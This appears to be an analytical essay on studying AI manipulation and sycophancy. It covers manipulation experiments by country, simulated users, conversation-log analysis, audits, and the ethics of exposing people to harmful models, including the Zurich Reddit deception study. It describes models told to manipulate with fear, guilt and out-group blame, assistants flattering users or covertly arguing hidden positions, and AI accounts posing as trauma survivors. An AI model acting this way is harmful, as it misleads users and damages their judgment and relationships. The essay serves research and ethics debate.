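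The percentages below come from the published counts. "Strengthened" means someone who was neutral or already leaned the right way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. "Switched" means someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.

| | Cards | AI, hidden goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
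| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance:** strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health:** strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

An AI judge checked the model's answers in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and blaming an out-group. Instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of answers with at least one cue from 8.8% to 30.3%. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between participants randomly assigned to the model with these instructions and those assigned to the model without them.

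A modest difference could still exist. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the effect of the manipulative instructions on the rate of switching sides runs from a decrease of about 3 percentage points to an increase of about 10. The outcome measure is also crude, since moving from 49 to 51 counts as a switch but moving from 90 to 55 does not.

Outside public policy, the instructions sometimes mattered. They produced more strengthening in finance and health, and 55% of people switched supplements, compared with 41% when the model had only the hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues did not count cues in those conversations because they had validated their judge only on policy. Their conclusion that more cues don't reliably mean more influence therefore rests on the policy conversations alone. In finance and health, nobody knows whether cues or something else in the instructions made the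 difference.

The health results also depend heavily on what the AI is compared with. When it was given only a hidden goal, the AI strengthened the preferences of fewer people than the cards did. The cards were made to look like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, while participants found the AI repetitive and not very knowledgeable.

### Which cues go with which outcomes

Akbulut and colleagues also found that, across the policy conversations, people were less likely to move toward the model's position if the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs if it had maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information.

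A model may try guilt only after the person has turned down its other arguments, and someone that resistant was unlikely to be persuaded anyway, so these results don't show that guilt trips backfire. The invented table of apologies has the same problem. The researchers also tested up to 32 combinations of cue and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two could look significant by chance. Instructing the model to use a single, randomly chosen cue would settle the question.

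The cue count is not fully reliable. The AI judge agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but its accuracy against human raters was only 57% on a set of hard cases. Such errors usually weaken correlations, so a real link between cues and outcomes could be stronger than it looked.

### Differences between countries

Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in five of 12. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to act, for example by signing or paying, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. This is another reason not to infer behavior from attitudes.

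Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that results on manipulation may not carry over from one country to another. They may well be right, but these tests combine all three conditions, including the cards. If Indian participants simply sign more petitions whatever they have read, the countries will differ even if the AI has exactly the same effect in each. The relevant comparison is

(AI − cards in India) − (AI − cards in the UK)

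The policies also differed. Indian participants, for example, considered replacing farm subsidies with cash. Testing in several countries still makes sense, because nothing here suggests that the effects are the same everywhere.

### Simulated users

Developers can also have a second language model play the user. Akbulut and colleagues did this for public policy, with simulated users who were either well or badly informed and either resistant or compliant.

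| Share of answers with a manipulative cue | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| AI, hidden goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| AI told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |

The simulation produced the right order, and in both columns the instructions roughly tripled the rate. But simulated users drew more than twice as many manipulative answers as real people did, probably because they behave differently in conversation. So simulated users may be good enough for comparing two versions of a model, but not for estimating how much manipulation real users will encounter.

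Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had several models write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each.

Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was correct. When the assistant endorsed a belief that an AI judge considered wrong, Luna objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, corrected it. A simulated brother might therefore reject flattery that the real one would welcome. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement more as people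 do, but they pushed back about twice as often after a challenge. AI models also did the labelling, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative, too similar in style and too generous with positive feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so simulation is a poor way to find out whether an effect differs between populations.

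More realistic simulators would not necessarily solve this. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that the realism of a simulator's answers was only weakly related to how accurately it estimated an intervention's effect, and that making the answers more realistic could make those estimates worse. A simulator can correctly reproduce how people's answers relate to each other and still misjudge how an intervention would change those answers.

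A simulated user has no later conduct to observe. A researcher can ask the simulator whether the user later apologised to his sister, for example, but the answer is a prediction about people, and the researcher still has to check it against an experiment with people.

### Conversation logs

Companies also have records of what real users wrote. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

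Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. Users asked "am I wrong", and the assistant called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" without helping the users work out what they themselves valued. These conversations matter for research on quarrels, and the logs are good evidence that they happen.

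It is much harder to see whether such a conversation changed anyone. Sharma and colleagues counted a harm as "actualized" only if the conversation contained a sign of it, such as regret. By that standard, 0.018% of conversations (about 270) led to actions that went against the user's values. Some users had sent their partners or relatives messages written by the assistant, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". This is valuable evidence of real behavior toward real people, which few experiments have recorded.

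Sharma and colleagues found no actualized distortion of moral judgments, but their method could hardly have detected it. If a conversation convinces a man that his sister is a narcissist and he stops calling her, he sees nothing to regret and has no reason to tell the assistant. The more completely the conversation changed his judgment, the less likely he is to complain. The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so they would miss anything he said in a later chat.

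For these reasons they consider their figures a lower bound. They're probably right about how often people acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it, but the figures may not be a lower bound on the harm the assistant caused. Someone who regrets sending an AI-written message might have written a worse one themselves, and the logs have no comparison group.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose from late 2024 to late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The rise may be due to the new Claude models that had recently come out, a change in which users gave ratings, or users becoming more willing to confide in an AI.

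User ratings would be a poor proxy for effects on people. Conversations with disempowerment potential received more thumbs-up than average, while those with signs of actions that went against the user's values received fewer. People may well approve of a script when they get it and regret it after using it, so a rating collected before they use it would count in the assistant's favor.

A company could learn much more by linking its logs, with users' consent, to a randomised field experiment like the one proposed earlier for quarrels. The logs would show what each person was exposed to, and the follow-up survey would measure the effect.

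### Model cards and European rules

Developers publish some of their test results in model cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Akbulut and colleagues note that several companies have begun to mention manipulation or related risks in model cards and similar documents. Google's late-2025 documents for Gemini 3 Pro also included results from the experiments with people. The cue rates and the detailed results by subject and country appeared only in the later paper, so readers of the model card couldn't compare the model's behavior with its effect on people.

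Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under the Act, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A slight drop in people's readiness to apologise would probably not qualify as significant harm, even if it affected millions of users.

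Such a definition is hard to test before release, because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to see whether a model can cause it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured small, harmless outcomes as a sign of larger ones. They also argue for counting manipulative attempts, partly because developers can reliably observe a model's behavior before release. Counts of manipulative cues could give early warning if they were strongly associated with outcomes, but they weren't in the policy experiments.

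Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require audits before release, using measures such as the action endorsement rate. Such an audit would catch a blatantly flattering model, but developers could easily game the rate. If a model clearly approves in 90 answers and clearly disapproves in 10, its rate is 90%. If the developer makes 60 of the approving answers vague, they drop out of the calculation and the rate falls to 75%. Users might be no better off, since people often read neutral replies as approval. An auditor could make gaming harder by publishing the shares of all answers that clearly approve, clearly disapprove, or do neither, and could occasionally rerun the human experiment with the versions that score best and worst.

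## The ethics of exposing people to harmful models

To find out whether a flattering assistant stops people apologising, researchers have to give one to people who might otherwise apologise. In the study of real quarrels sketched earlier, with roughly 800 pairs in each group and a 7-point drop in the rate of apologies, the study would stop about 56 people in the flattering group from apologising. Some would have had nothing to apologise for, but others would have wronged someone who is still waiting to hear from them.

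It is hard to justify an experiment that researchers expect to cause large and lasting harm, but they learn little about such harm from one that causes only small, reversible effects. Most have kept the harm small. Cheng and colleagues designed their experiments to minimise risk, and they warn that real-world effects could be far more severe because commercial models also approve of much more harmful actions. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, and they list its absence among the limits of their own. Both positions are reasonable, but as a result nobody has experimentally measured the most worrying effects.

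### Rules for research on people

American research ethics grew out of the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. The US Department of Health and Human Services provides the text in *Read the Belmont Report*. The report has three principles. Respect for persons means letting people make informed decisions for themselves and protecting those less able to do so. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing benefits, and minimizing risks. Justice means sharing the benefits and burdens of research fairly.

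The commission cites the physiologist Claude Bernard's view that researchers should not injure one person, whatever the benefit to others. But it points out that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, which may expose people to risk. It offers no formula for weighing that risk against what might be learned.

In practice, ethics boards, which US universities call institutional review boards, weigh a study's risks against its benefits. The Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with people, exempts some low-risk studies from full review, including studies of "benign behavioral interventions". MRDC's *Exemptions 45 CFR 46.104*, a copy of the rule from the US Army's medical research command, lists the conditions. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact. Researchers must also have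 no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. One of the rule's examples is having people divide a small amount of cash between themselves and someone else, a task known as the dictator game.

A study that adds a three-minute chat to the dictator game probably qualifies. A study of lasting moral change is much less likely to, because researchers can't both predict that a model will do lasting damage to people's relationships and assure a board that a significant lasting impact is unlikely. The honest way to resolve this is to argue that the effect will be minor for each participant but important across millions of users.

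An advisory committee explained the exemption in guidance that HHS (2017) published. The committee takes "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours, all on a single day, although researchers can collect data for longer. In one of its examples, a nursing home plays background music in patients' rooms every night for two weeks. The committee considers this benign but not brief, so the study does not qualify. A study involving a month of daily chats with an assistant wouldn't qualify either, so a board would have to review it.

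Studies that deceive participants must meet an extra condition. Under the wording adopted by the Social Security Administration, participants must be told in advance that they will be unaware of or misled about the study's nature or purpose, and must agree to this. Universities also set their own conditions. UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance* (2023) requires that the missing information be unlikely to meaningfully affect people's willingness to take part, and forbids misleading them about anything that could be substantively upsetting. BYU's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* requires researchers to justify the deception, show that the alternatives are inadequate, debrief participants and respond to any distress.

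Researchers could test UNC Charlotte's first condition by describing the study in full to a separate group of people beforehand and asking whether they would still take part. If a third of them refused to use an assistant that might make them less willing to apologise, the researchers would know that the information they planned to withhold affects people's decision to take part.

The federal committee also considered a fake dating app on which a member of the research team rejects every student. The students know that the researchers are withholding something, but the committee would still refuse the exemption because many would feel ashamed or humiliated, both when rejected and when debriefed. In research on sycophancy, the closer equivalent may be the model that criticizes users, rather than the one that flatters them. Half the participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats described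 a real conflict to a model instructed to treat their behavior as morally unacceptable. The researchers worried about the effects of flattery, but criticism was probably more likely to upset participants during the study.

### Safeguards in four studies

| | Review | What participants knew | Limits on harm | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Company board with independent academics as chairs | A cover story, such as testing a health platform | Invented charities, funds and supplements; small bonuses | Video, text and a compulsory quiz |
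| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | Stanford's board approved the study | They would discuss a conflict with an AI | Four kinds of ambiguous past conflict | A statement that the researchers had assigned the AI's stance |
| Teng and colleagues | The University of Hong Kong's board approved the study | They would chat with an AI and rate scenarios | Short scenarios about strangers | No debriefing reported |
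| Velez and colleagues | Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt | They might meet persuasive information | A restrained instruction; alerts about unsafe chats | No debriefing in the ethics statement |

Inventing the products was a good idea, because a false belief about a supplement nobody can buy is nearly harmless. Akbulut and colleagues also stopped participants from leaving the browser window, to keep them from looking up the charities. But the policies were real, so someone whom the model frightened into supporting live facial recognition left with an opinion on a real question. A compulsory quiz checked whether participants had understood the debriefing, but the researchers took their last measurements before the debriefing, so they can't tell whether participants' opinions returned to where they started.

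Cheng and colleagues allowed only four kinds of conflict, which probably kept out most cases of violence or abuse. The consequences could still vary widely, since one of the four, "excluding someone", could mean excluding them from a party or from a father's funeral.

Teng and colleagues got signed consent but did not tell participants that the chatbot would try to change their ratings, and they instructed the chatbot never to reveal which direction it was pushing. They also told it to give support if a participant became distressed. The scenarios were mild, such as a judge taking a case that involves a friend, so any harm was probably slight. But they present the changes as lasting and call the spread of such influence "alarming". Researchers who believe they have changed participants in this way owe them an explanation, right after the final survey at the latest. Teng and colleagues may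 have given one without reporting it.

The exemption for Velez and colleagues' experiment is a bit puzzling, because eight weeks of covert arguments isn't brief by the federal committee's standard. However, Velez and colleagues don't specify which exemption the universities applied, and the committee's guidance is only advice. The risk was surely low, since adults hear arguments about economic policy all the time. Consent is harder to defend, because participants agreed that they might encounter persuasive information without knowing that their own assistant might have secret instructions to argue against them. Asking the assistant might not have helped, because the default model didn't reveal its instructions in the researchers' simulations.

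Their earlier experiment on social media had a sensible safeguard that others could copy. If a user mentioned personal distress, the assistant had to drop its arguments and respond to the person's situation, and it was never allowed to discourage anyone from seeking professional care.

### Experiments on people who never agreed

Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Nobody on the forum knew about the experiment. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some had false identities, such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to guess the person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

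The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after collecting the data. They apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but argued that the importance of the subject justified breaking the rule. They said that a person had checked every comment before it was posted and that a realistic test required that people not know about it. The university's ethics commission had warned them that the project was exceptionally challenging and recommended that they inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish the results.

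Facebook's best-known experiment was subtler: for a week in January 2012, it hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users. When it hid positive posts, people used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, an effect of 0.02 SD. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock described the experiment in 2014, in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

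The paper treats users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Kramer, who worked for Facebook, also argued that the effect on each person was tiny and that the company needed to know whether friends' posts were making people unhappy. He later conceded that the benefits of the research might not have justified the anxiety it caused. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal then published an expression of concern about consent and users' inability to opt out.

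Kramer's defense about the size of the effect is stronger than the one about consent. Few people read a data policy, and even someone who had could hardly have guessed that Facebook would try to alter their mood. The Zurich researchers lacked even that consent, and they lied about who was speaking. When a machine posed as a rape survivor, forum members who replied with painful memories of their own didn't know they were confiding in a machine.

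Velez and colleagues later showed that researchers can run a field experiment on hidden persuasion with consenting participants, though requiring consent made their sample very selective.

### "The models are already in public use"

Researchers can defend giving a flattering assistant to a few hundred people by arguing that millions already use one. This defense is fairly strong for Cheng and colleagues, whose flattering model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. It doesn't apply to Velez and colleagues' hidden instruction to argue an assigned side, because the ordinary assistant almost never argued that side.

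Even with an ordinary commercial model, the argument works only for people who would have had a similar conversation anyway:

extra harm = harm per conversation × number of participants × share who would not otherwise have had one

If half of the 800 people in the flattering group would have taken their quarrel to a similar assistant anyway, the study would have caused about 28 of the 56 missing apologies. The share caused by the study is probably larger among recruits who rarely use AI. Recruiting people who already ask an assistant for personal advice would reduce the extra harm and make the result more relevant to real users.

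Letting people take a risk is also different from assigning it to them. Cigarettes are widely sold, but no ethics board would let researchers give them to non-smokers to study the effects. A study of people who already smoke is easier to defend, particularly if it tries to help some of them stop.

### "Debriefing undoes the effect"

There is good reason to doubt that debriefing people at the end of a study returns them to where they started, as researchers often assume. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them scores unrelated to their answers. Even after learning that the scores were false, students given high scores rated their own ability higher than students given low scores rated theirs. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how false impressions persist after correction, worked much better.

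A likely reason is that people build their own explanations around what they hear. A man who hears from a chatbot that his sister overreacted may remember three other times she did. If he later learns that the researchers chose the chatbot's opinion, the opinion loses its authority, but he still has his own memories. Another problem is that most participants in the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues said the advice hadn't influenced them. Someone who believes that has no reason to correct for its influence.

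Changes in factual beliefs appear easier to undo. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o persuade people of conspiracy theories, a second conversation that corrected the claims reversed the new beliefs. This suggests that a debriefing should be about as thorough as the persuasion. Such a debriefing is harder to arrange for a quarrel, since there may be no fact that shows who was right.

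Beliefs can persist when nobody corrects them. In the social media experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose assistant had defended social media were less inclined to agree that scientists consider it harmful. The difference was 0.19 SD while the instruction was active and 0.1 SD eight weeks later, though it was no longer detectable in the final survey. Telling participants in a sentence or two what the assistant had left out might have ended the effect much sooner.

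The only way to know whether a debriefing worked is to measure the outcome again afterwards, in both groups:

share of the effect left = difference between groups after debriefing / difference before it

In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, repair ratings differed by 0.49 points. If debriefing had reduced that difference to a hypothetical 0.15 points, about 30% of the effect would have remained. Researchers shouldn't rely on answers given right after debriefing, because participants have just learned what the study was about and which answer would be reassuring. A survey a few weeks later, with questions about other events mixed in, would be more trustworthy.

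A result of "no significant difference" wouldn't be enough either, since a small study could easily miss a remaining effect. The researchers should decide in advance how large a remaining effect they would accept, then show that the true effect is probably smaller. Estimating it to within 0.1 SD takes about 770 people per group.

Debriefing conflicts with the study of lasting change because it is meant to undo the effect that researchers want to follow. If they debrief participants on the first day, a later survey measures the effect of the conversation and the debriefing together. If they wait a month, participants spend that month with a judgment that the researchers think the conversation distorted, and some will act on it. Waiting is easier to defend when participants rated a fictional manager than when they discussed an ongoing quarrel in their own family.

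### "Concealment is necessary"

People who know that an assistant will flatter them may discount what it tells them, so a study that fully informs participants might miss an effect that ordinary users would experience. Two 2026 papers cited by Velez and colleagues offer some evidence for this. According to their titles, perceived political bias makes language models less persuasive, and a brief lesson about AI helps protect people from political persuasion. But Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after an explicit warning. Concealment is therefore sometimes necessary, and researchers need evidence that their own study requires it.

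Researchers also don't need to hide everything. Patients in drug trials know that they might get a placebo, but not whether they got one. An AI study could similarly tell everyone that some assistants agree with users more than usual and others less, and that the researchers will reveal which was which at the end. That comes close to the federal condition on deception. Both groups would be equally alert, but more alert than ordinary users, so the study would probably underestimate the effect on people who suspect nothing.

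A pilot study could measure how much the warning matters. The researchers would use a harmless topic, such as which of two fictional holiday resorts is better, and warn only half the participants. If the warning made little difference, they would have no good reason to conceal more in the main study.

The Zurich researchers' claim that people had to be unaware is correct only for the question of how well undisclosed AI accounts persuade people who think they are talking to humans. But they could have learned a good deal without the deception. The forum's moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' arguments on a copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on the forum's members. Such a test would have been an imperfect substitute, because it measures how convincing raters find the arguments, not whether the original poster changed their mind.

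### "The knowledge protects many more people"

Research that exposes people to a harmful model can, on average, prevent far more harm than it causes. Suppose a million people a week ask a flattering assistant about a quarrel, and the flattery lowers the rate of apologies by 7 percentage points. That is 70,000 fewer apologies a week. A study with only a 1% chance of persuading the company to fix the problem would prevent the loss of 700 apologies a week on average, compared with a one-time loss of 56 from the study itself.

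The argument depends on that 1%, though. If users like today's level of flattery, as the evidence on preferences suggests, a company may do nothing in response to the study. A study too small to find the effect protects nobody, so a weak design is an ethical problem as well as a scientific one. An unpublished study is also unlikely to help anyone. In the Zurich case, there was no good choice left by the time the researchers withdrew their paper. Forum members had already borne the risk, and publishing would have rewarded the researchers for ignoring consent.

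Bernard objects that benefits to strangers can't justify an injury. Consent answers much of this objection, because an adult can reasonably accept a small risk to help others, as volunteers in vaccine trials do. This argument is therefore much stronger for Velez and colleagues' volunteers than for forum members who never volunteered.

It is also weak for the sister. She misses out on an apology because of a study she has never heard of. The rules focus on participants, and researchers who never contact her may not have to treat her as one, even though her brother has told their chatbot about her private life. Similarly, if anyone in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues ended a friendship on the flattering assistant's advice, the trial harmed that friend.

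Recruiting both people in a quarrel lets the other person choose whether to take part, but probably limits the study to pairs on fairly good terms. If researchers recruit only one of them, they could exclude conflicts with people who depend on the participant, such as a child or a frail parent. They could also end every session by asking participants how the other person would tell the story. That question would protect the other person, but any effect measured later would reflect both the flattery and the reminder to consider the other person.

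### Leaving out the people most at risk

Cheng and colleagues mention cases that link sycophantic AI to self-harm and suicide. Researchers should not assign a flattering model to anyone at risk of either. The Belmont Report accepts that protecting some people can mean excluding them. Teng and colleagues studied healthy volunteers, none of whom reported a history of mental disorder. The federal exemption for benign interventions covers only adults, but Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of US teenagers said they have serious conversations with AI instead of people.

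Exclusion barely changes the average result, which makes it easy to forget what is missing. Suppose flattery shifts most people by 0.1 SD but the most isolated 5% of users by 0.4 SD. The average over everyone is

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.115 SD

A study that excludes isolated users finds an effect of 0.1 SD. It misses about a sixth of the total effect and provides no data on the people most affected. Detecting their 0.4 SD effect directly would take about 100 isolated users per group, which means giving the flattering model to 100 vulnerable people.

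It is safer to start with people at low risk and include more vulnerable ones only if the first results are reassuring, but the research may then stop before it reaches the people most likely to be harmed. Researchers can also include vulnerable people in studies where the only change is meant to help them, such as a less flattering assistant with clearer routes to human support. The Belmont Report calls for periodically reconsidering who lacks autonomy, and a lonely adult can usually decide whether to join such a study.

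### Tests on a company's own users

Companies routinely show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. The Common Rule generally doesn't apply when a company funds these tests itself, so no outside board has to approve them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it blatantly flattered users. OpenAI later explained that tests on small groups of users had looked good because people seemed to like the new version. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' research also preferred flattering replies.

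People can be unfair to companies that test changes on their users. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019) found that people often disapprove of a randomised test of two options even when they would accept either one for everyone. A company that tests a change on 1% of its users exposes fewer people than one that releases it to all of them untested. OpenAI could have avoided exposing its other users to a harmful model if its small tests had measured the right outcome.

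That defense doesn't cover a test in which one version is objectionable in itself. If a company suspects that a more flattering assistant damages people's relationships and gives it to some users to see whether they stay longer, those users are in much the same position as Facebook's. Outside review would be most useful for tests that deliberately change how an assistant responds to moral or personal questions, and far less useful for tests of details such as button color.

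Akbulut and colleagues' review board is a partial solution. It belongs to Google DeepMind, but independent academics chair it. Their independence helps only with projects that reach the board, and a company that decides for itself what counts as research can avoid submitting an awkward test for review.

### Less harmful designs

For many purposes, the best option is to give some people a better assistant than the default, such as a less flattering one, and leave the rest with the default. Nobody then gets more flattery than they would have had anyway. If people with the less flattering assistant apologise more when they are at fault, the difference measures the harm done by the default. The study can't show what an even more flattering model would do, so researchers would have to guess by extending the trend. They also need to check that the new assistant is actually better, because one that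 criticises users more readily might lead someone to go back and apologise to an abusive partner.

Researchers could also pay regular users to stop using AI for personal advice for a month. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did something similar with Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), and found that four weeks without it slightly improved people's well-being. Such a study measures the assistant's whole effect, including any good it does, so it can't isolate the effect of flattery. If two years of flattery have permanently changed someone, a month off won't reverse the change, so the study will miss the most lasting harm. People who rely on an assistant for support may suffer without it, and others will switch to a different one without saying so.

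Capping the number of conversations limits the harm directly. In the earlier example, twenty daily conversations add up to a shift of 0.88 SD, and stopping after five would limit the shift to 0.41 SD. But researchers then couldn't observe whether people have grown tired of the flattery or come to depend on it by the twentieth conversation.

In longer trials, an independent group can review the results as they arrive and stop the study if the harm passes a limit set in advance. The limit has to allow for repeated checks, because testing the data five times at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Trials that stop early also tend to exaggerate the effect, because they stop when the measured harm happens to be high. A stopping rule works only for harm that shows up quickly in something the researchers measure, so it might respond to weekly ratings of loneliness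 but would miss a friendship that ends six months later.

Researchers can contact all participants again after a month or two and offer help to those who need it. A participant who is still estranged from his sister, for example, might be offered a conversation with a trained mediator. Researchers should budget for this help from the start and pay for it whether or not the average effect was significant, since some people may have got worse even if the average effect was zero. Once the help begins, the study can no longer measure how long the original effect would have lasted. Researchers can take a last measurement just before they offer help, but they shouldn't postpone the offer to get a longer follow-up.
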